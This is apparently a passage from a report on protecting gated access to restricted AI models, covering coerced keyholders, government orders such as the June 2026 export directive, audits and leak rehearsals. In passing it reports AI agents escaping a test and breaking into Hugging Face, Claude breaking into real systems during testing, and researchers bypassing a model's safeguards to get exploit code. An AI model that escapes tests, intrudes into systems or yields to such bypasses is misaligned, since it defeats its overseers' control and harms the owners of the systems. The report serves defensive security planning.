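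Delaying most of these decisions does little harm. Anthropic already takes days or weeks to admit an organisation to its upper tiers, and a developer rarely needs to move weights at an hour's notice. When it does, for example after a fire in a data centre, it can restore them from an encrypted copy at another approved site without exporting them.

### Secret and rotating holders

Keeping the holders' names secret can protect them from kidnappers, but colleagues usually know who approves what. Secrecy also prevents anyone outside the company from checking that the holders are independent of one another. ICANN instead publishes its volunteers' names, which it can do because an attacker can't use the volunteers without getting into the building.

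Choosing approvers at random after each request arrives gives some of the benefit of keeping their identities secret, because an attacker can't know in advance whom to coerce. If software picks three of a developer's 12 trained approvers for each request, an attacker who has already coerced three of the 12 has a 1 in 220 chance that it picks exactly those three. He could keep submitting requests until it does, so the system should limit repeated attempts and raise an alarm after a run of them. An ordinary three-of-12 cryptographic scheme doesn't provide this protection on its own, because any three shares work. The gateway has to enforce the random choice, and it needs protection from its own administrators.

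A rota drawn up on Friday for Monday would give attackers the weekend to prepare. The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears* reports the prosecution's opening claim that knowing who the keyholders were and when they worked was essential to the robbery.

### Duress codes

A duress code is a second PIN or phrase that seems to work normally but secretly raises an alarm. CertiK recommends that families at risk agree on emergency code words. Duress codes are cheap to set up, but they work only if a terrified person is willing to risk someone else's life by using one.

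Experienced attackers also expect an alarm. The prosecution said the Belfast gang asked where the panic buttons were and knew that McMullan had attended a talk about kidnapping the week before. They told him to forget what he had learned there. The alarm also has to work, and Ward's lawyer claimed that a panic button at the bank wasn't connected.

A duress code could open a decoy account that looks unrestricted but leads to the ordinary model, but the hostage would suffer if the attacker discovered the deception. After the keyholder entered the code, the attacker could test the account by asking for an exploit that the ordinary model refuses to write, much as the Belfast gang tested the bank with one bag of cash.

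A duress code is safer when combined with a delay. If every genuine request takes three days, the normal code and the duress code can both produce a message that the request is pending. The attacker sees nothing unusual, and the security staff have three days to involve the police. They should avoid any visible reaction, such as locking the keyholder's account, until the hostages are safe.

### Easy to close, hard to open

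The SL5 Standard warns that requiring two-person approval can be dangerous when safety depends on an immediate response. If three people had to agree before the developer could suspend a stolen account, the thief would still have access while staff looked for the third person.

The developer can let any one of five holders close the gate while requiring three to open it. With the earlier 10% figures, the chance that nobody is available to close it is 1 in 100,000. But an attacker has a 41% chance of being able to force at least one holder to shut out every defender, which might suit a criminal about to launch a large attack. A closure by one person should therefore be narrow where possible and end after a day unless others confirm it. Reopening should restore only the previous settings, or an attacker could force a closure to slip in a change.

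American nuclear missiles have long worked on a similar principle. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also needs a second crew in another centre, and other crews connected to the same missiles can send a command to stop it. A wider rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, and both people present must be able to recognise a wrong act by the other. A second approver who can't tell a routine test of the model weights from an export of them would not meet that standard.

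The nuclear rule requires more than one person to carry out a launch order, but an American president can give that order alone. AI companies can have the same weakness. If a chief executive can tell all five holders what to sign, and they are used to obeying, an attacker needs to coerce only the chief executive. Holders should have written authority to refuse, and at least some should be people the chief executive can't fire.

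### When the attacker reaches enough holders

A threshold scheme proves that enough shares were used, but not that the people holding them were willing. Three holders acting at gunpoint produce the same signature as three who have read the request and agree with it. A larger threshold only increases the number of people an attacker has to coerce.

Cryptography also doesn't help if the attacker deceives the holders instead of threatening them. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve large transfers. The hackers had tampered with the web page where the approvers checked the transaction, so the theft looked like a routine transfer and each of them approved it. An AI developer's holders should read each request on a separate device that shows what they are really signing.

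A successful attacker then gets whatever the signature allows. Approval for one named organisation to use the model for 14 days, with a limit on requests, exposes far less than the power to admit anyone. The holders' approval to run a model should never also count as approval to export it.

A developer should also tell its keyholders in advance to cooperate if someone threatens them or their families. Employees who think they are expected to resist may hide a threat or try something dangerous. The developer can honestly give this instruction only if one person's cooperation isn't enough to release the model. It should also make public that nobody can release the model alone or quickly, because keyholders are safer when criminals know beforehand that kidnapping one of them won't work.

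## Dealing with government orders and pressure

A government can coerce keyholders by sending their employer a legal order. The keyholders can't call the police, and refusing may be a crime. A three-day delay that would strain a gang is little obstacle to a government. One order can bind every keyholder in the country, so a threshold scheme helps only if too few keyholders live there to meet the threshold. The government can also forbid the company to disclose the order, so customers may never learn why their access changed or who has read their records.

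A government may also have good reason for an order. Its spies may have learned that a foreign intelligence service has infiltrated the programme, or that a new model is more dangerous than its developer thinks. A developer therefore shouldn't plan to resist every government order as it would a criminal's demands. It has to work out which orders it must obey, and how to obey them without doing more damage than they require.

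### What a government might order

| Order | Example | What it does | Can the developer undo it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close access | The US directive of June 2026, in practice | Stops defenders' work | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Change who qualifies | The same directive, as written | Removes some defenders for reasons unrelated to their conduct | Yes |
| Open access or drop limits | The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic in early 2026 | Allows uses that the developer had refused | Only for future use |
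| Hand over records or weights | Britain's 2025 notice to Apple, for records | Gives the government customers' secrets or a permanent copy of the model | No |

There seems to be no public case of a government forcing a developer to surrender the weights of a gated model.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. The US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

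At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order included Anthropic's foreign employees. An analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

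Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Harvard Law Review describes as a confidential way to tell one company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has often sent such letters to American chip firms about sales to China. In June the department applied the method to people typing questions into a model that stayed on American servers. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented.

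The letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. It cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets it require licences where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to such users. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release.

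Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the letter gave no details of the concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that no developer could release a new frontier model if regulators applied this standard to everyone.

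Anthropic later tested the claim and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders can easily test other companies' models. If the result is correct, the directive barely reduced what attackers could do. The government could still answer that it didn't know this on 12 June. A model with hundreds of millions of potential users had been out for three days, and if the bypass had turned out to be general, a short closure would have done less harm than leaving the model available.

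On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). About 100 American organisations regained access, roughly half the number in Glasswing, but foreign partners had to wait. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

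The release came with conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman quote Lutnick reserving the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change", so the department kept its leverage after the emergency had ended.

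The duty to report could affect verified defenders more than ordinary users, because their work looks like an attack and most alarms about them are false. If Anthropic passed on every alarm, the US government would receive details of foreign companies' security tests. Anthropic could avoid this by reporting only cases that a reviewer has confirmed. It could also tell customers in advance what it will report.

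### What defenders lost

The National Security Agency was among the users that lost access to Mythos 5, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. The NSA hires only American citizens, so the directive didn't require cutting off the agency. It lost access because Anthropic had no way to apply the order narrowly.

Eighteen days is a tenth of a six-month lead over open models. The real loss was probably smaller, because the directive didn't affect Anthropic's other models, and partners who still had Mythos Preview could presumably go back to it. But the interruption was abrupt. Developers' automated work froze mid-task, and companies hurried to switch to other models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude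 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised customers to list every tool that called Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including tools that switched to the newest model automatically.

Foreign defenders learned that they could lose a model overnight through no fault of their own. Some European lawmakers called the power to cut off access a "kill switch", Sobhan reports. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that such cut-offs will push other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese.

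A second American supplier protects a defender against an order aimed at one company, but not against a policy aimed at all of them. If unrelated orders took each of two suppliers offline for 18 days a year, a defender with both would expect to lose both at once for less than one day a year. But two American suppliers answer to the same government, so their outages may not be unrelated. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI said it would limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners the government had approved.

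For defenders outside the United States, the safest fallback is an open-weight model on their own machines. It will be some months behind the leading models, but nobody can switch it off. They should test it on real work before an emergency to make sure it can read their code.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The June directive restricted a model that Anthropic wanted to offer, four months after another part of the government had punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions.

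The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply the model without the company's limits.

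Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, an official had emailed the company to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to order the wider boycott, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

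A federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way, two to one, on 25 September. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their reading of the law, and that Congress had different threats in mind.

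On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely, based on the court's past record (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The dispute shows what pressure to loosen access controls can look like, although it wasn't about verified defenders. The government could threaten Anthropic's business rather than order it to remove a safeguard. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A smaller developer might have given in without telling anyone.

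### Compelled help in other countries

Glasswing has members in more than 15 countries, and each member has to obey its own government as well as Anthropic's terms. A government that wants a restricted model may find it easier to pressure a local member than the developer. Many members run power or water systems, which the state often owns, so the government might not need an order.

Britain's dispute with Apple shows how secret such orders can be. In January 2025 the government gave Apple a notice under the Investigatory Powers Act, reportedly demanding a way to read encrypted cloud backups anywhere in the world. The law forbids a company to reveal such a notice without permission, and the public learned of this one from *The Washington Post*. Apple didn't have the keys to those backups, and in February it stopped offering this level of encryption to new British users instead of building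 a way in.

Apple also challenged the notice before a special tribunal, which refused in April to keep even the basic facts of the case secret. In August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a second notice, this time covering only British users.

The text of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law is broader. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Lawyers disagree about how far the law applies abroad, and another article requires intelligence work to respect people's lawful rights. But in practice a Chinese company would have little chance of refusing. Anthropic has excluded companies with majority Chinese ownership since September 2025, but that rule doesn't cover an approved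 company based elsewhere that has a subsidiary or engineers in China.

A narrower Chinese rule may matter more to defenders. Since 2021, it has required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares these reports with China's main civilian intelligence agency. A partner that used Mythos to find a flaw in a product it sells in China might have to report the flaw to the ministry before patching it.

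A developer can reduce what these laws expose. It can ask applicants which governments could compel them, where their staff and files are, and whether they could legally disclose an order. It can then approve only the offices that need the model, keep exploits out of countries whose laws it considers risky, and require partners to report any demand they may legally disclose. Partners can't report demands made under secrecy orders, so these terms work best when the developer also limits partners to a few user accounts and sets access to expire.

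### Checking that an order is genuine

Criminals can also pretend to be the government. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' data to hackers who forged emergency requests from the police. If a letter arrives late on a Friday and allows 90 minutes to comply, there is reason to suspect a forgery.

The developer should have a lawyer on call to verify government requests by calling the agency back on a number the developer already had. The developer can suspend access while the lawyer checks, because it can quickly reverse a suspension. It shouldn't export weights, release records or remove safeguards until the lawyer has confirmed who sent the request and that the sender has the legal power to make it. To test this procedure, an evaluator could get the board's consent to send a forged order on a Friday evening and see what staff do.

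### Legal protections

In June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asked for a process, set in law, that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI also opposed making case-by-case approval permanent. The commitments developers made at the White House in September are voluntary, so they don't provide such a process.

The European Union's approach is closer to what Anthropic wanted. Its AI Act is a published law that lets officials demand information about a general-purpose model and evaluate it. RUSI contrasts this with President Trump's order of 2 June, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to models above a classified threshold.

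A statute helps only if officials have to follow it. On 18 June, members of Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as export law requires before it names an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had done no review and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

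A better law could allow an immediate closure but end it after seven days unless officials gave written reasons to the developer and to a judge cleared to see secret evidence. The June closure would then have needed two renewals, and the government would have had to show its evidence within a week.

Courts are too slow to do this alone. Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures within a month, but her final ruling took six months, about as long as a gated model keeps its lead. The June directive ended after 18 days, apparently before any court had ruled on it. American export law also exempts most of these decisions from the usual rules for reviewing agency actions, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. Court review is more useful for orders to open access or surrender data, because the developer can ask a judge for a delay before doing anything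 irreversible.

Publishing the number of orders received would let outsiders notice a change. American companies may publish counts of certain secret national security demands, but only in ranges such as 0 to 499. A gated programme might receive one order in a year, and a range that wide wouldn't distinguish one order from none. Separate counts for each type of order, published after a fixed delay, would reveal more without identifying an investigation. Some companies instead regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret orders, and stop when it is no longer true. American courts haven't settled whether a government can force a company to keep publishing it.

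### Designs that limit what the developer can hand over

Spreading keyholders across several countries protects against orders to open access or release the weights, but not against orders to close access, since closing should need only one person. However, a directive like June's might bar foreign keyholders from taking part, and a government could order the company to replace them. Each added country also brings another government that can pressure a keyholder or block a legitimate decision.

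A developer can also build a system so that the developer itself can't do what a government might demand. The Pentagon's own copies of Claude came close to this. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic couldn't see the prompts and couldn't "access, alter, or shut down" a model after delivery. So nobody could have forced Anthropic to reveal what Pentagon staff had asked.

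The same design would ruin a gated programme, because a developer that can't see how its model is used or revoke access loses most of the advantages of keeping the weights. Anthropic could enforce its limits on military use only by contract, and it would have been equally unable to stop an intruder.

The developer of a gated programme should let customers hold the encryption keys to their own prompts and answers, so that it has nothing readable to hand over if a government demands them, but it should keep the power to suspend accounts.

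Apple's case shows the limit of this approach. Apple couldn't read the backups, so Britain asked it to change the system so that it could. But such a change takes time and many engineers, which makes the order harder to keep secret and gives the company a chance to go to court.

### Who should control the gate

People who favour government control argue that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. They also point out that officials have intelligence that developers lack, and that most people a reckless release would harm aren't the developer's customers. Their other concern is that a general can't plan an operation around a tool if its maker may object to the operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

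Opponents answer that governments can use the same powers to punish companies they dislike. Lin's finding of retaliation supports this fear, though the appeals court viewed the parallel case differently. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that export controls and restricted releases concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and distract from patching and other work that would make systems safer. RUSI adds that without a common standard, each developer has to bargain with the government alone. A company that has just received a damaging label can't easily refuse the government's next request, even if compliance is officially voluntary.

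The Stimson Center's argument applies to developers too. Without government control, a few executives, also unelected, would decide which hospitals and banks get the best defensive tools.

The type of order should matter more than who has the final word. An elected government can reasonably have the power to shut off defenders' access quickly, provided it must soon explain why, because defenders lose days or weeks if the shutoff is a mistake. An order to remove safeguards or copy the model's weights should need a judge's approval in advance, and the developer should be free to argue against it. If such an order is mistaken or abusive, it may do permanent harm, and it could give the government itself the offensive tool that the access controls were meant to restrict.

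## Auditing a programme and rehearsing for a leak

Customers, insurers and regulators know little about a gated programme's security except what the developer tells them. They can ask for evidence instead.

### Evidence and pass marks

The table lists what to request for each weak point. The pass marks are judgements, because there seems to be no official standard for gated access.

| Weak point | Evidence to ask for | What would count as a pass | What a written assurance leaves unproved |
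|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Results of test applications with forged documents, front companies and borrowed identities; the number of genuine defenders refused | None of 60 test applications succeeds, and most genuine applicants get in | Whether approved employers really check their staff |
| Accounts | The login method behind every session last month; an attempt to use a copied session token on another machine | Every upper-tier session began with a hardware key, the copied token fails, and the help desk refuses a reset by phone | Whether an administrator has made exceptions since somebody signed |
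| Insiders | A list of everyone who can reach the model, including suppliers' staff; the server's own access records | The two match, ten users of the auditor's choice can each name their current task, and a former employee's login fails | Whether the list leaves anyone out |
| Monitoring | Unannounced test misuse from an approved account, with the times of the first alarm and the cut-off | Automatic limits within an hour and a reviewer's decision within a day | How much misuse nobody noticed |
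| Weights | A list of every copy and everyone who can read it; an attempt to smuggle out a dummy file of the same size | The limit on outgoing data holds, and staff get an alarm on the first day | Whether somebody has already copied the weights |
| Keyholders | A chart of what each person could do alone, including resetting colleagues' logins; a planted request to export weights | Nobody can export weights or drop safeguards alone, and another holder cancels the planted request in time | Whether holders would refuse an order from the chief executive |

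A developer's claim to have reached one of RAND's Security Levels is also a written assurance until somebody tests it.

The auditor should choose which accounts and dates to examine, because a developer that knows the choice in advance can tidy up those records. Even a fair sample proves less than it seems to. If a share *f* of accounts has some weakness, the chance that a random sample of *n* accounts misses all of them is about

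$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-f)^n$$

If 5% of accounts still allow a password login, an auditor who checks ten accounts has a 60% chance of finding none of them. She needs to check 59 accounts to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 if only 1% of accounts allow a password login.

The same arithmetic applies to enrolment. If 60 forged applications all fail, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the checks stop at least 95% of similar ones, though a better forger might still get through.

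### From a signature to permanent access

The weakest form of assurance is self-attestation, in which the developer or customer signs a statement about itself. An outside tester with no special access can check a little more, for example by applying with a false passport, but can't see who inside the company has access. An auditor needs confidential records to check that.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular audits of this kind for leading developers. Independent experts would verify a company's safety and security claims, using deep but secure access to non-public information. The audits would cover the whole company, including the risks of model misuse and data theft, so they would include a gated programme.

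They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and mainly judges a particular system. They call the first level the peak of current practice. The second level requires more non-public information and less trust in the company's statements, and they want the most advanced developers to reach it soon. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. For a gated programme, a first-level auditor might read the developer's list of users, and a second-level auditor might compare it with the server's records. A fourth-level auditor could also tell whether someone had forged those records.

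Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. They recommend occasional deep reviews, a new review after each major release or serious incident, and automated checks on settings that change daily. Gated programmes change so quickly that an audit of Anthropic's or OpenAI's from July 2026 would now describe arrangements that no longer exist. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain from more auditing, but the point about expiry holds regardless.

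A company can limit an audit so tightly that it proves little. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, only one outside investigation followed. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers spent six days on it at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. The break-in also fell outside California's reporting law, which covers a narrow class of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. The theft of a defender's account would probably fall outside it too if nobody were injured, so an outsider can't treat the absence of a report as evidence of safety.

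Goyal and colleagues also measured which resources help an auditor most. More queries and computing power helped more than a view of the model's internal workings when estimating how unfairly it treated two groups. That view was decisive, however, for detecting a developer that passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. They ran both tests on small, simple models, so the results only suggest what might hold for a whole programme. An auditor probably needs many test applications to measure how often enrolment fails, but needs access to the system that produces the records to investigate whether they are false.

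Outside evaluators who work inside the company provide the most continuous form of assurance, because they can see what happens between formal audits. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few such evaluators with a larger body of auditors who have less access but more independence. A gated programme would benefit from both groups.

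### Auditors as targets

An auditor with deep access is another insider. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally pass one company's secrets to another. Evaluators can create other accidental risks, as Anthropic found when Claude broke into real systems during tests that involved a partner's environment.

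Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI report that Google supported, list seven risks of letting outsiders evaluate a model. These are theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists. Their controls follow six principles, which would apply to an audit of a gated programme roughly as follows:

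- **Least privilege:** someone who audits logins gets the login records but no access to the model.
- **Need-to-know:** only the auditor who reviews the keyholders learns their names.
- **Data minimisation:** the records identify customers by number unless the auditor needs a name.
- **Time-bound access:** the auditor's account closes itself on the last day of the job.
- **Assume breach:** the records stay on the developer's machines, in case a thief already controls the auditor's laptop.
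- **Proportionality:** deeper access brings stricter controls.

Hurel and colleagues divide the controls into technical, procedural and contractual ones, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. Assigning them matters for a job such as closing an account, which each side may assume the other has done. Charnock and colleagues add measures from other industries, including separation of duties, personnel screening, logs of every file an auditor opens, and on-site reading rooms. The RUSI framework is based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and its severity ratings are only indicative.

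The auditor's report also needs protection, because it lists every weakness in the gate. The developer should keep the full version on its premises until it has fixed the problems, then let the auditor publish a summary.

### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

Attackers can exploit weak points that aren't on an auditor's list. In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup, told Anthropic it had used AI agents to find ways into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026).

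The agents got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. This took under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic says Cathedral had already spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours cover only the approach that worked.

Cathedral's draft report says the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Some of those messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts at customers and partners and some basic account records. It said the researchers did not reach source code,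 model weights or users' conversations with Claude.

Cathedral called the intrusion a wake-up call for every American company and said it had minimised its access to data. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications and broken the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic ended the access the same day.

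Both sides have an interest in their version. Cathedral sells security tools, and one of its founders reportedly took part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, read the draft at *The Washington Post*'s request. He thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to a report by the Chinese outlet Ifeng (凤凰网), *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

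The intrusion is weak evidence about the gated tier. There is no public sign that Cathedral enrolled under a false identity, took over a verified defender's account or used a restricted model. The weights stayed safe, but that doesn't prove much either, because neither side has said that the agents tried to reach them after getting in.

But the systems they did reach could help someone attack the gate. An attacker could use customer contacts to choose whom to phish and personnel files to choose whom to bribe or threaten. Chat messages may also reveal the names of unreleased models, which helped the Discord group find Mythos Preview. It isn't public whether the contacts included verified defenders. An auditor should therefore check what someone could learn about defenders and keyholders from the sales and personnel systems, even if those systems have no connection to the model.

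### The White House deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed the first deadlines.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and hire an outside auditor to do the same, by 31 December. A Chinese financial news report, 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), says the companies are also to publish a roadmap of technical controls by then, covering areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to set minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model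 safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that board reviews are also scheduled for January.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal notes that companies face no penalty for missing a deadline.

The announced deadlines don't mention gated access, so it is unclear whether the commitments cover it. An auditor whose job is to monitor model safety might examine how a company admits defenders and protects their accounts, or only test the model's behaviour. The auditors are due a month before the minimum controls, so at first they may have no common standard to apply. A customer should ask to see the auditor's terms of engagement, because a company could meet the December deadline with an auditor who never looks at the gated programme.

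### Rehearsing a leak

A developer can pass every test in the table and still respond badly to a leak if its staff have never practised. A small control group should plan each rehearsal, use harmless material and be able to stop the exercise. Other staff should know that rehearsals happen, but not when. The group should vary the time of day and pay most attention to the slowest response. If staff take 20 minutes, 40 minutes and nine hours to end the access in three rehearsals, an attacker will prefer the conditions that led to the nine-hour response.

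One exercise simulates a stolen account. Late on a Friday, a tester copies the session token of an engineer who has agreed to take part and uses it from another city. He asks the AI for harmless stand-ins for exploits, first within the engineer's approved scope and then outside it. If the token doesn't work from another city, he repeats the exercise from her own workstation, as malware would.

In the first hour, the system should ask for a touch of the engineer's hardware key and restore ordinary safeguards if none comes. A reviewer should phone her firm and begin the full revocation procedure. By the end of the first day, investigators should have traced what the tester took, drafted warnings to the software's makers and given the engineer her access back.

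The control group records the minutes from the tester's first request to the first alarm and from the alarm to the cut-off, the number of requests the model answered, and the hours of work the engineer lost. The tester also keeps a list of the files he opens. If he opened 12 and the investigators found nine, they missed a quarter of the stolen files.

A rehearsal for a supplier leak starts with an email from an invented journalist to the developer's press office. The email includes a screenshot of the restricted model and names a supplier, but gives no account name. Within an hour, the security team should have heard about the email, blocked the supplier's access to restricted models, saved the supplier's logs and compared the accounts that used the model with the approved list.

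On the first day, the developer gets a list of the supplier's users, checks whether the same route works through other suppliers, arranges other access for defenders who relied on this supplier, and drafts a notice to customers. According to 凤凰网, after the Cathedral intrusion Anthropic kept the affected software switched off until the suppliers confirmed a fix. In a rehearsal, a tester should also try the old route again, because a supplier's confirmation is only another written assurance.

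The group should record how long the email took to reach the security team, and how long staff needed to work out who had used the model through the supplier since its launch. It should also count the people who could reach the model without being on the approved list, and the defenders who lost access.

In the **threatened keyholder** rehearsal, a keyholder who has volunteered asks to export a dummy file and gives the duress signal. This rehearsal needs more care. Nobody should stage violence or let relatives or colleagues believe someone is in danger, and the police should know beforehand.

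In the first hour, a small team contacts the police and blocks the export, but leaves it showing as pending on the volunteer's screen. The team phones the other holders to check on them, because a group message might appear on the volunteer's device. On the first day, it follows police advice, arranges protection for the other holders' families, and prepares a replacement for the volunteer's share of the key, to issue once the volunteer is safe.

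The control group records how long it took to reach the police, how many holders the team contacted, how many people learned of the threat, and whether anything on the volunteer's screen could have alerted an attacker.

The group should then repeat the exercise without a duress signal, so that the export can fail only if a colleague questions the request or another holder cancels it. If the export of the dummy file goes through after three days, the delay gave no protection, because nobody used it to check the request.
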